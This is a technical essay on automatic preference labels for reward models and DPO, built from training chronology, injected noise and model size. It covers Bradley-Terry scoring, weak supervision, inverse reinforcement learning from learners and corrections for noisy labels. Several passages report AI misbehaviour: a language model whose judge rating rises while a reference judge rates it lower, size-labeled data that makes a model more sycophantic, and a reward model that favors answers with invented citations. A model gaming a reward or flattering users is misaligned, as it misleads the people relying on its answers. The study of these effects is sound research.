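# Training chronology as a noisy labeler of preference data

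## Preference labels and the orderings that can replace them

A preference label records which of two outputs for the same task is better. Developers use these labels to train language models, game-playing programs and simulated robots toward goals that nobody has managed to write as a formula. The label usually comes from a person who has looked at both outputs, or from a second AI model acting as a judge. Some researchers have tried a cheaper source, the order in which a training run produced the outputs. If a model improves as it trains, its later output is probably better, so researchers can label the pair without inspecting either output.

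An ordering of this kind is sometimes wrong. Its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong, which pairs it gets wrong, and whether a model trained on it still learns the right thing.

### From pairs to scores

Two outputs and their label make a preference pair. A reward model is a model, usually a neural network, that learns from many such pairs to give any single output a score. Training requires some rule that connects scores to labels, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

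P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and A wins with probability 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88, since only differences count.

Even with perfect scores, the formula predicts that the judge will pick B about 12 times in 100. In training, each pair adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. For the pair above, the loss is 0.13 if the label favors A and 2.13 if it favors B. The gradient on the scores is also about seven times as large when the label favors B, which helps correct the scores if the model was mistaken but makes them worse if the label was wrong.

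The same arithmetic works for behavior that unfolds over time. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns from ranked trajectories. A trajectory is one recorded run of an agent through a task. For each pair of trajectories, their network scores every moment of both recordings, adds up each recording's scores into a predicted return, and puts the two returns into the Bradley-Terry formula.

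A developer ordinarily uses the reward model in a second stage, in which reinforcement learning adjusts a policy (the model that produces the behavior or text) to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under the penalized objective has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solved for r, this makes the reward of an answer equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so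 the extra term cancels in the score difference. What remains is a loss that trains the language model on the pairs directly:

−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. A faulty label then acts on the language model itself, without the intermediate stage at which a developer could test a reward model before using it.

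### Three automatic orderings

An automatic ordering is any rule that ranks outputs without a judgment of the outputs themselves by a person or a judge model.

A *chronological label* marks the output produced later in training as the preferred one. Suppose an agent is learning the Atari game Breakout, and the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current policy, every 50 updates. Each checkpoint plays one game. The chronological label ranks the twelfth checkpoint's game above the first one's, regardless of score. Brown and colleagues collected their Breakout recordings on this schedule, and they also tried ranking by time alone on simulated walking robots. For chatbots, *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) presents DITTO, a method that starts with a handful of expert demonstrations, samples answers from the language model at successive rounds of training,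 and ranks answers from later rounds above those from earlier ones. DITTO's developers observed that their models tended to improve with each round, but they do not guarantee that this order is right. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) combines chronology with a judge model's scores, taking rejected answers from a past version of the model and chosen answers from a future one.

A *noise-level label* marks the output with less injected noise or corruption as preferred. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) used such labels in their method D-REX, described in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They trained a policy to imitate recorded play, then made it choose a random action a set fraction of the time. For Atari games the fractions were 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, with 20 recordings at each level. Each recording ranks above every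 recording made with more noise, so the 100 recordings yield 4,000 ordered pairs. With a chatbot, one could change a digit in the working of an arithmetic answer and prefer the original. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggest targeted corruption of this sort as a source of pairs.

A *model-size label* prefers the output of the larger model. This has solid support in board games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained many agents with AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search over future moves. They found that playing strength in Connect Four grew as a power of the number of network parameters until the agents came close to perfect play. For chatbots, Geng and colleagues preferred the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. *Olmo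 3* (2025), the report on an openly released language model of the same name, describes DPO on pairs with a much wider size gap, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one.

Model size is not always a good proxy for ability. *CodePMP* (2024) compared pairs of code-writing models and found that the larger model did better on every dimension when both came from the same family, but that results were inconsistent when they came from different families.

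### Uses for a label when the run already had an objective

A chronological label can look redundant, because anyone who has the objective of the training run that produced the outputs could presumably use it to score them.

Often, though, an observer does not have the learner's reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes a setting in which the observer sees a sequence of the learner's policies, along with trajectories from each, and tries to find the reward that explains why the learner moved from one policy to the next. The learner may also be a person, who has no explicit reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who samples a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treated the early choices as informed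 would get this viewer's taste wrong, while one built to assume that choices improve would put more weight on the later ones.

The other motive is to outperform the best recorded output. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, normally looks for a reward under which the recorded behavior is close to optimal. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every behavior then ties for best. A single pair with a strict order rules out that reward. Ordered pairs also allow extrapolation, because whatever increases from the bad recordings to the mediocre ones may mark a good one if it increases further.

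A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far training can follow such a direction. They set out to increase the number of bold section headings in answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which initially averaged 5.9 per answer. After DPO on pairs that ranked an answer with three headings above one with two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. With the labels reversed, it fell to 1.1. Both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model already wrote, so the increase came from the order within the pair. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to surpass the last checkpoint, provided the pairs rank the better answer higher.

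### Weak supervision

Weak supervision is a familiar practice in machine learning that labels data with rules that are easy to write and right more often than not, then models their errors. *Data Programming* (2016) framed these rules as labeling functions, small programs that each label some part of the data, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a working system. One example in *Snorkel* searches medical papers for claims that a chemical causes a disease. The labeling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names and returns "true" if the chemical comes first, returns "false" if the disease does, and abstains if the word is missing. A label model, which is a statistical model of the rules, then estimates how reliable each rule is and combines their votes into a probability for each item.

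Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, applied this to preference pairs, using labeling functions, which are rules that take two answers and either pick one or abstain. A rule's *coverage* is the share of pairs on which it picks an answer, and its *accuracy* is the share of those picks that agree with the true reward. The true reward is the standard that the labels should reflect, which is a known score in a simulation and human judgment elsewhere. On a large set of human-labeled dialogues, the rule "prefer the longer answer" had a coverage of 89 percent and an accuracy of 52 percent, barely better than chance. A rule against offensive words reached 60 percent accuracy but covered only 1.3 percent of the pairs. Accuracy also depends on the data, and the length rule reached 70 percent on a smaller set of expert-labeled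 answers.

An automatic ordering does not have to be perfect to compete with human labelers, because they make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues paid crowdworkers to compare videos of Atari play, collected six opinions per pair, took the most common one and discarded ties. The resulting labels were 63 to 88 percent accurate when measured against the true game scores, depending on the game.

In this scheme, all three automatic orderings are labeling functions with very high coverage. D-REX abstains only when two recordings share a noise level. A user could make the chronological labeling function abstain too, for example when two checkpoints are close together, which would reduce coverage but might improve accuracy.

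Unlike the length rule, these orderings are based only on where an output came from, not on the output itself. Their errors are not necessarily random, because they can still depend on the content of the pair. If training makes a chatbot wordier, the later answer will usually be the longer one, and the wrong labels will be concentrated in pairs where the longer answer is worse. Such errors are systematic, meaning that they recur on pairs with some recognizable feature, and a reward model can learn that feature.

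### Three premises of a chronological label

The later output in a pair is correctly labeled as preferred only if the learner has improved at its own objective, that objective matches what people want, and the improvement shows in that particular pair.

The first premise, that performance improves over training, can fail because runs stall and sometimes get worse. Formal definitions of learning can allow this too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, use the "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall against the best possible behavior must shrink toward zero over time. Such a learner can still make terrible choices late in training, as long as they become rare. If a run deteriorates for a while, the wrong labels come in a block, because every pair that spans the bad stretch is likely to be wrong in the same direction. Labels based on noise level rely on a similar premise, that more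 noise means worse performance. Brown and colleagues tested it for D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games and found a nearly steady decline on average, though *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that the decline may not hold in more complex domains.

Failures of the second premise are harder to notice because the learner's own measure keeps going up. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a run in which a language model was trained against a judge model. Between steps 320 and 460, the language model's rating from that judge rose from about 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in other units. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 301 points means that the earlier version would win about 85 percent of comparisons, so a chronological label between those two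 checkpoints would be right about 15 percent of the time by the reference judge's standard. The run does not show whether human readers would agree with the reference judge.

Model-size labels have a similar problem when the larger model does more of something people do not want. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3's DPO data, which included 125,000 size-labeled pairs and 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. The model trained only on the size-labeled pairs was more inclined to agree sycophantically with users than the model trained only on the judged pairs.

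The third premise is about the gap between an average and a single case. By the formula of Neumann and Gros, a Connect Four agent with twice as many network parameters as its opponent has an expected score of about 0.65, counting a draw as half a win. The larger agent is better, but the smaller one still takes roughly a third of the points. The same gap appears with chatbots. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked answers from models with 30, 13 and 7 billion parameters to train a reward model. They conceded that their assumptions about which answer was better were "often wrong", enough that the unfiltered pairs made training unstable.

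Cutting recordings into clips adds further label noise. T-REX trains on short clips that inherit the label of their whole trajectory, so an idle moment from a strong game can be labeled better than the best rally of a weak one. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced this noise by starting the clip from the better game at a time step no earlier than the clip from the worse one.

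## What a learner's progress reveals in theory about its reward

### The accuracy of one chronological label

A later checkpoint that is better on average still loses some comparisons. How many it loses depends on the size of the improvement relative to the luck in each recording. Suppose that the returns of an early checkpoint follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the returns of a later one follow the same distribution shifted up by d. Take one recording from each. The later return minus the earlier one is also normal, with mean d and variance s² + s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The chronological label is correct when this difference is positive, which has probability

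accuracy = Φ( d / (s√2) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An improvement of half a standard deviation gives an accuracy of about 64 percent. One standard deviation gives 76 percent, and two give 92 percent. If the policy got worse by one standard deviation, the label is right only 24 percent of the time.

Chronology labels pairs more accurately when both outputs answer the same prompt, because the prompt's difficulty affects both and cancels in the difference. If half of the variance in reward comes from the prompt, an improvement of half a standard deviation makes the later output better in 69 percent of same-prompt pairs, compared with 64 percent of pairs from different prompts.

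The formula can also guide how far apart the checkpoints should be. In an example with ten checkpoints and one recording each, the policy gains half a standard deviation from each checkpoint to the next. Labels on neighboring checkpoints are 64 percent accurate, while the label on the first and last is almost certainly right. Accuracy averages about 85 percent over all 45 pairs. Dropping the nine neighboring pairs raises the average to 90 percent, and also dropping the pairs two steps apart raises it to 94 percent, with 28 pairs left. Saving checkpoints more often over the same run lowers the average toward 80 percent, because a larger share of the pairs are close together.

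Brown and colleagues created errors by swapping neighbors in a correct ranking and found that T-REX tolerated wrong labels on up to about 15 percent of pairs. If a developer used every pair from the imaginary run, the error rate would be right at that limit. Real runs often improve quickly at first and slowly later, so late checkpoints need wider spacing than early ones.

### Inferring the reward from the updates

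A chronological label records only which of two outputs came first. Other researchers have tried to use the whole change in behavior between one policy and the next. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) assumed that the observed learner constantly improves by a rule called soft policy improvement. The learner first estimates Q(s,a), the future reward it would collect by taking action a in state s and then following its current policy, plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It then switches to a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/α). Lowering α shifts the learner from choosing almost at random to picking the action with the highest Q(s,a) nearly every time.

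An observer can run this rule backward. Taking logarithms shows that α log π₂(a|s), where π₂ is the new policy, equals Q(s,a) minus a term that depends only on the state. Q itself is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so removing that later value leaves a reward:

r(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ].

Here π₁ is the old policy, γ is the discount factor that shrinks future rewards, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the possible next states. Two consecutive policies are therefore enough to recover a reward, though it may differ from the learner's actual reward by a "shaping" term, which adds some quantity f for the current state and subtracts its discounted value for the next state. These additions cancel along a trajectory and leave the best policy unchanged.

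In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues started with a learner that moved at random and let it make one soft improvement, which raised its score from −19.7 to 0.72. An observer that knew both policies exactly recovered a reward from this single step, and an agent trained on that reward scored 5.68, the best possible. When the observer had only 1,000 sampled moves per update, the agent still outscored a learner that followed the assumed rule, by 4.68 to 4.18. When the learner used a different rule, Q-learning, the agent scored 3.65 and the learner 3.99, a difference well within the noise.

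Jacq and colleagues also tested the observer on four simulated robots, scaling the scores so that the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots, but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that often falls early in training. They suspected that the observer had mistaken lying on the ground for a rewarding state, since a fallen robot stays there. The observer started each test with a copy of the learner's last policy, so only the part of a score above 1 is evidence for the recovered reward.

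Constant improvement is a strong assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* notes that many algorithms violate it and that human learners have setbacks too. Its method, LOGEL, assumes instead that the learner moves its policy parameters θ in the direction that most increases expected return. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights ω, each update has the form

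θ_(t+1) − θ_t = α_t G_t ω,

where α_t is the step size and G_t is a matrix of how strongly each parameter affects each feature. Every update then gives the observer a set of linear equations for ω, which ordinary least squares can solve.

An update step that is too large can lower the return even though it points in the right direction. When it does, the chronological label across that step will usually be wrong, but the step still satisfies the equation and helps to identify the reward.

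In a grid world, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of four kinds of learner, including some that did not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four. LOGEL also found a good reward for Hopper, but it had a considerable advantage. Its reward combined two features the researchers had picked in advance, distance moved and action size, while the competing method had to fit a neural network.

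*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) fitted a neural network as the reward instead of using such features, but assumed that the observer knows the learner's update rule and learning rate. Because the learner's policy changes after every episode, the method grouped 15 consecutive episodes and treated them as if they came from one policy. On a 7-by-7 grid, a policy trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited.

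Larger bundles give more data but mix policies that differ more, so this method works best on stretches of training where the policy barely changes, which is also where chronological labels are least accurate. The theory gives the method much weaker support than the experiment does. With bundles of 15 and the discount factor of 0.999 that Sivakumar and colleagues used, their bound on the policy error is uninformative unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in the probability they assign to any set of actions.

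### Guarantees without an update rule

Someone observing a person or a model whose training recipe is secret doesn't know the learner's update rule, so they can't work backward from it to the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what such an observer can still infer. In the simplest version of their setting, a learner picks one action a_t in each round t and receives a reward R*(a_t). A predictor sees the actions but not the rewards, and proposes a reward function R_t in every round.

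They considered two kinds of learner. The first is the no-regret learner. Its regret after T rounds is its total shortfall against always taking the best action,

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ max_a R*(a) − R*(a_t) ],

and it must stay below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the predictor in a similar way. In each round, they took the action that R_t ranks highest and measured its shortfall under the true reward. The sum of these shortfalls is the *best-response distance*, and they proved that a predictor can keep it at or below 1 + f(T).

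The proof uses a simple predictor that, in each round, assigns a reward of 1 to the action the learner took in the previous round and 0 to everything else. Its top-ranked action is the learner's previous one, so its shortfall in round t equals the learner's shortfall in round t − 1. These shortfalls sum to at most the learner's regret, f(T). The first round has no previous action to copy, and a wrong guess there adds at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total is at most f(T) + 1. With f(T) = √T, the total after 10,000 rounds is at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. In tasks with several states, the predictor copies the last action taken in each state, and the number of states replaces the 1 in the bound.

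The guarantee is sound, but it covers only imitation. A recommendation system that always suggested the last kind of film its user chose would satisfy it. If that kind of film disappeared from the catalog, the proposed reward would not help choose a substitute.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that no predictor can do much better with a no-regret learner in general. Consider a learner that takes action 1 in every round. It has zero regret if action 1 is worth 1 and the others nothing, and also if all actions are worth the same. Its behavior is identical in both cases, so the predictor must give the same answer. With three actions, the two possible rewards are (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which lie 0.82 apart, so the predictor's answer is on average at least 0.41 away from one of them, however many rounds it observes.

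Their second kind is the Boltzmann learner, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βR̂(a)). R̂ is its current estimate of the reward, and β sets how strongly it favors actions that look better. They assumed that R̂ approaches the true reward over time while β stays fixed. This learner never stops taking inferior actions, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 ends up choosing thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent. The reward for thrillers is then log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is log(30/10) ≈ 1.10 higher than for westerns.

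The predictor for this case counts how often each action has occurred so far, takes logarithms and divides by β. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so the predictor must also set the overall level by convention. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the largest error for any action shrinks toward zero on average, at a rate that depends on how fast the learner learns. The bound applies only after every action has occurred at least once, and it loosens as the rarest action becomes rarer. With β = 10, an action worth 1 less than the best one is chosen about once for every 22,000 choices of the best, so a nearly perfect learner reveals little even under this model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjectured a bound, without the penalty for rare actions, on the distance between the Boltzmann policies of the predicted and true rewards.

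The copying predictor uses only the latest action, and the counting predictor gives the first round as much weight as the last, so neither compares an early choice with a late one. An observer can recover the full reward from a Boltzmann learner because the learner keeps exploring, and the calculation does not use the order of its choices.

### Small regret without steady improvement

Vanishing average regret is a much weaker condition than improvement from each checkpoint to the next. For example, a learner choosing between two actions, worth 1 and 0, may have regret that never exceeds √T after T rounds. It may still take the good action for 9,900 rounds and the bad one for the next 100, because its regret is then exactly 100, the square root of 10,000. Chronological labels would be wrong on all 990,000 pairs of rounds with unequal rewards, because the better action came first in each pair.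 The copying predictor would still be within its bound of 101.

That learner is contrived. A more ordinary one makes a mistake only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so its mistakes become steadily rarer and its regret is again about √T. On average, these mistakes fall a third of the way through the run, so a good choice is about twice as likely to come after a mistake as before it. Chronological labels on the unequal pairs are therefore about 67 percent accurate, and longer training does not raise that figure. To trust the labels, a developer needs evidence that expected return rose between the two checkpoints in question, and that the rise was large enough relative to s.

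### What the order alone can recover

In the theory behind D-REX, Brown and colleagues treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and ask how far correct rankings narrow down the weights. Each ranked pair rules out the weights that would score the worse trajectory higher, all of which lie on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. If the planes had random directions, each would halve the remaining volume on average, and seven would leave less than 1 percent of the original volume. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample such random planes in practice. Pairs from a single training run are probably far from random, since checkpoints that keep changing in the same direction repeatedly produce nearly the same plane.

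They also derived a condition under which a policy trained on the learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrations. The best possible policy must outperform the demonstrations by more than

ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state and ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per state already requires a gap of 2 units of return. The condition is easier to meet when the recordings are poor, so checkpoints from the end of a successful run leave less room for a guaranteed improvement.

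Even correct comparisons can produce the wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with three actions, of which only the first is worth anything. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others nearly always take the second, but occasionally take the first. A fourth always takes the third. The data correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. If the middle two take the first action 5 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit assigns the entire reward to the worthless second action, because it has a fixed total of reward to distribute and two comparisons mainly favor the second action while only one favors the first.

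The example is less worrying for chronological labels because chronology can rank all the checkpoints. A complete ranking would also place the perfect demonstrator above the two mixed ones, and adding those two comparisons makes the same fit assign the whole reward to the first action. The risk is greater if a developer uses only some of the available pairs, for instance by comparing every checkpoint only with the initial one.

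An order also doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues showed that if the minimum gaps between successive policies were known, they would add up along a chain of comparisons. Three successive improvements of at least 0.1 would force the recovered reward to separate the best and worst policies by at least 0.3, which excludes rewards that are almost flat.

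For a language model, it is possible to write down what a reward model would learn from the order given unlimited data. Suppose that every pair contains one answer from an early checkpoint and one from a late checkpoint to the same prompt, and that the label always favors the late one. The scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss are

r(answer) = log[ π_late(answer) / π_early(answer) ],

plus a constant for each prompt. An answer gets a high score if training made it more likely, for whatever reason.

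A reward model trained on these labels can be poor at picking the better answer even when the labels look acceptable. Suppose quality and length vary independently and normally across answers, and training raises quality by half a standard deviation and length by two standard deviations. The labels are then 64 percent accurate, as the first formula predicts, but the reward model gives a standard deviation of length four times as much weight as a standard deviation of quality. Given two answers from the same checkpoint, it would pick the better one only about 58 percent of the time.

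In an ideal case, the reward model would learn exactly what the run was optimizing from the order of the checkpoints. If the late checkpoint is the best possible policy under a penalty for drifting from the early one, then by the formula behind DPO, the same log ratio equals the training reward divided by the strength of the penalty, again up to a constant for each prompt.

That objective may not be what people want. In the film example of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the learner is the viewer whom the system is supposed to please, so recovering the viewer's reward is enough. But if a chatbot trained against a judge model that overrates long answers, the recovered reward will also be too high for them, and a more accurate recovery will reproduce the judge's mistake more faithfully. LOGEL and the method of Jacq and colleagues, which invert the update rule, have the same problem because they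 also try to recover the reward that drove the updates. Detecting the mistake requires evidence from outside the run, such as human judgments of a sample of the pairs.

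## Which label errors a reward model tolerates, in theory and in label-flipping tests

With enough pairs, a reward model averages out random labeling errors. But if the same error recurs on pairs that share features the model can detect, the model learns it as part of what to reward, and more data reinforces the error.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeler would prefer output A to output B with probability p, and chance then reverses the label with probability r, whatever the outputs contain. The final label favors A if the original did and nothing reversed it, which has probability p(1 − r), or if the original favored B and chance reversed it, which has probability (1 − p)r. These add up to

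r + (1 − 2r)p.

The distance from one half is now (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2). As long as r is below one half, the favorite still wins a majority of labels, but a smaller one. If A scores 2 points more than B, clean labels favor A 88 percent of the time. With r at 20 percent, labels favor A 73 percent of the time, equivalent to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.99. With r at 40 percent, the figures are 58 percent and 0.31.

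It takes more data to detect a smaller majority. Random errors shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2r, and averaging n labels shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the number of pairs has to grow by about

1 / (1 − 2r)².

This comes to 2.8 times as many pairs at 20 percent errors, 6.3 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024, *Provably Robust DPO*) obtained the same factor from a bound on how far a model trained with a noise-corrected form of DPO falls short of the best one. The formula works well for close pairs but underestimates the number of labels needed for lopsided ones, where clean labels are nearly unanimous. Estimating the 88 percent preference above to the same precision takes 5.2 times as many labels when 20 percent are wrong, rather than 2.8.

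The formula also estimates the effect of dropping pairs of close checkpoints. In the ten-checkpoint example, all 45 pairs at 85 percent accuracy are equivalent to about 22 error-free pairs. The 36 pairs left after removing neighbors are equivalent to about 23, and the 28 left after the second cut to about 22. If the errors were random, the loss of data would almost exactly offset the higher accuracy.

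Smaller score differences are harmless when the developer only has to pick the best of several outputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the requirement for a reward model is *order consistency*, which means ranking any two outputs the same way as the true reward does. Every order-consistent model gives the same candidate the highest score, however close together its scores are. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the developer can lower the penalty to compensate.

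Sun and colleagues also proved that close agreement with noisy labels implies some agreement with the true order, but the guarantee is weak. It applies only to models that match more than 85 percent of the labels, which is impossible on fresh pairs if 20 percent of the labels are wrong at random. Even for a model that matches 99 percent, the guaranteed agreement with the true order is at most 60 percent.

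Shrinkage matters more in DPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that perfect training would multiply the reference model's odds between two answers by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer the better answer. With p at 88 percent and β at 0.1, this factor is about 485 million. If 20 percent of the labels are randomly wrong, it falls to about 19,000. Suppose the reference model gives the worse answer a million times the probability of the better one, which is quite possible with long texts. Perfect training would then reverse that ranking with the clean labels but not with the noisy ones.

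### When random errors disturb the ranking

Noisy labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The model requires score differences to add up, so if A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, A must be 4 points above C. With 20 percent random errors, each 2-point difference looks like 0.99 points, but the 4-point difference looks like 1.32 instead of 1.97. Large differences shrink more than small ones because, on average, at most 80 percent of labels will favor the better response.

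This can reverse a ranking when outputs are compared with different alternatives. Suppose outputs A, B, M and C have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0. The data compare A directly with C, but B only with M, and M with C. With 20 percent random label errors, A appears to be 1.3 points above C. B appears to be 0.8 above M, and M 0.8 above C, so B appears to be 1.6 above C and ranks above A. More data of the same kind would not help, but an equal number of direct comparisons between A and B would restore the right order. Chronology can supply these comparisons at no extra cost if A and B come from different checkpoints.

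### A loss that corrects for the error rate

If the developer knows r, the loss itself can compensate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for any task with two possible labels, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the idea to DPO and reward models. Write L(recorded) for the usual loss on the recorded label and L(reversed) for the loss on the opposite one. The corrected loss is

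[ (1 − r) L(recorded) − r L(reversed) ] / (1 − 2r).

For the pair with a score difference of 2, setting r to 20 percent changes the loss from 0.13 to −0.54 if the label favors A, and from 2.13 to 2.79 if it favors B. If the correct label is A, the recorded label is A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.13, and on average the model trains as if the labels were clean.

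The correction assumes that r is known, below one half and the same for every pair. In their experiments, both groups tuned r by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data. Estimating r without human labels is a separate problem.

The subtraction also lets the loss fall without limit as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The usual loss cannot fall below zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues showed that the correction adds r / (1 − 2r) to the weight of every pair in the gradient. When 40 percent of the labels are wrong, this adds 2 to a weight that otherwise never exceeds 1. The proofs assume limits on the loss or on the size of the model's parameters, and a large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly may need similar limits.

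A common alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one, with weights 1 − r and r. This keeps the model from exceeding 1 − r confidence in any label, but it does not undo the shrinkage. Another option keeps the ordinary logarithmic loss and builds the errors into the predicted probability, fitting r + (1 − 2r)p to the labels instead of p. This loss does not equal the clean loss on average, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object, but with the right r and unlimited data its minimum is still at the true scores. It also cannot fall below zero.

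Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by having GPT-2, an early language model, continue the openings of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped each label with a probability of 40 percent. According to the formula for how much more data noisy labels require, this made their 10,000 training pairs equivalent to about 400 clean ones. The reviews' average score for positive sentiment, out of 1, was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched DPO on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the averages were 0.78 with the usual loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction.

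These conditions were favorable because the experimenters had flipped labels at random, knew the error rate, and had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. On real dialogues, where they did not know the rate, assuming 10 percent worked best. With that setting, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model improved by 51 percent over its starting point, compared with 46 percent with ordinary DPO.

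### Errors that depend on the pair

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) generalizes from random errors to error rates that vary from one item to the next. In preference data each item is a pair, and the algebra above applies to each pair separately. The favorite stays the same wherever the error rate is below one half, so labeler accuracy must exceed one half on every kind of pair, not just on average. When it does, Menon and colleagues proved, a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1 / (1 − 2r_max) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where r_max is the highest error rate on any item. If the highest rate is 45 percent, even on only one kind of pair, this factor is 10.

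Label errors can change the strength of preferences even when they leave every favorite unchanged. Suppose clean labels favor the better output 90 percent of the time in one pair and 70 percent of the time in another. With error rates of 40 and 5 percent respectively, these become 58 and 68 percent, so the clearer preference now looks weaker. This can reverse a ranking, as in the example with A and B. Menon and colleagues found that errors preserve the order of the probabilities if they are most common where the clean labels are closest to an even split and become rarer away from it, and if they also meet a condition on how the two possible errors differ. Errors from luck roughly follow this pattern, because luck decides close comparisons more often.

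These results also assume a model flexible enough to represent the right answer. Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a linear classifier trained with a loss from a standard family can perform close to chance even when all the label errors are random.

A chronological label is fixed once it is clear which output came later. The randomness is in which checkpoint produced which text. The label favors the better of two texts more than half the time only if training raised that text's probability by the larger factor, according to the log-ratio formula for language models.

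Suppose one labeler is right on 65 percent of pairs and makes its errors at random. A second is right on 85 percent, but whenever exactly one of the two answers contains an invented citation, it prefers that answer, even though the honest one is always better. If 8.2 percent of answers contain an invented citation, such pairs make up 15 percent of the total and account for all of the second labeler's errors.

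The 65 percent labeler needs about 11 times as much data as an error-free one to produce a reward model that ranks the answers correctly. The 85 percent labeler's reward model ranks every answer with an invented citation above every honest answer, however much data it is trained on. Suppose the developer uses best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If each answer has an 8 percent chance of containing an invented citation, the 85 percent labeler's reward model picks an answer with one 74 percent of the time from 16 candidates and more than 99 percent of the time from 64.

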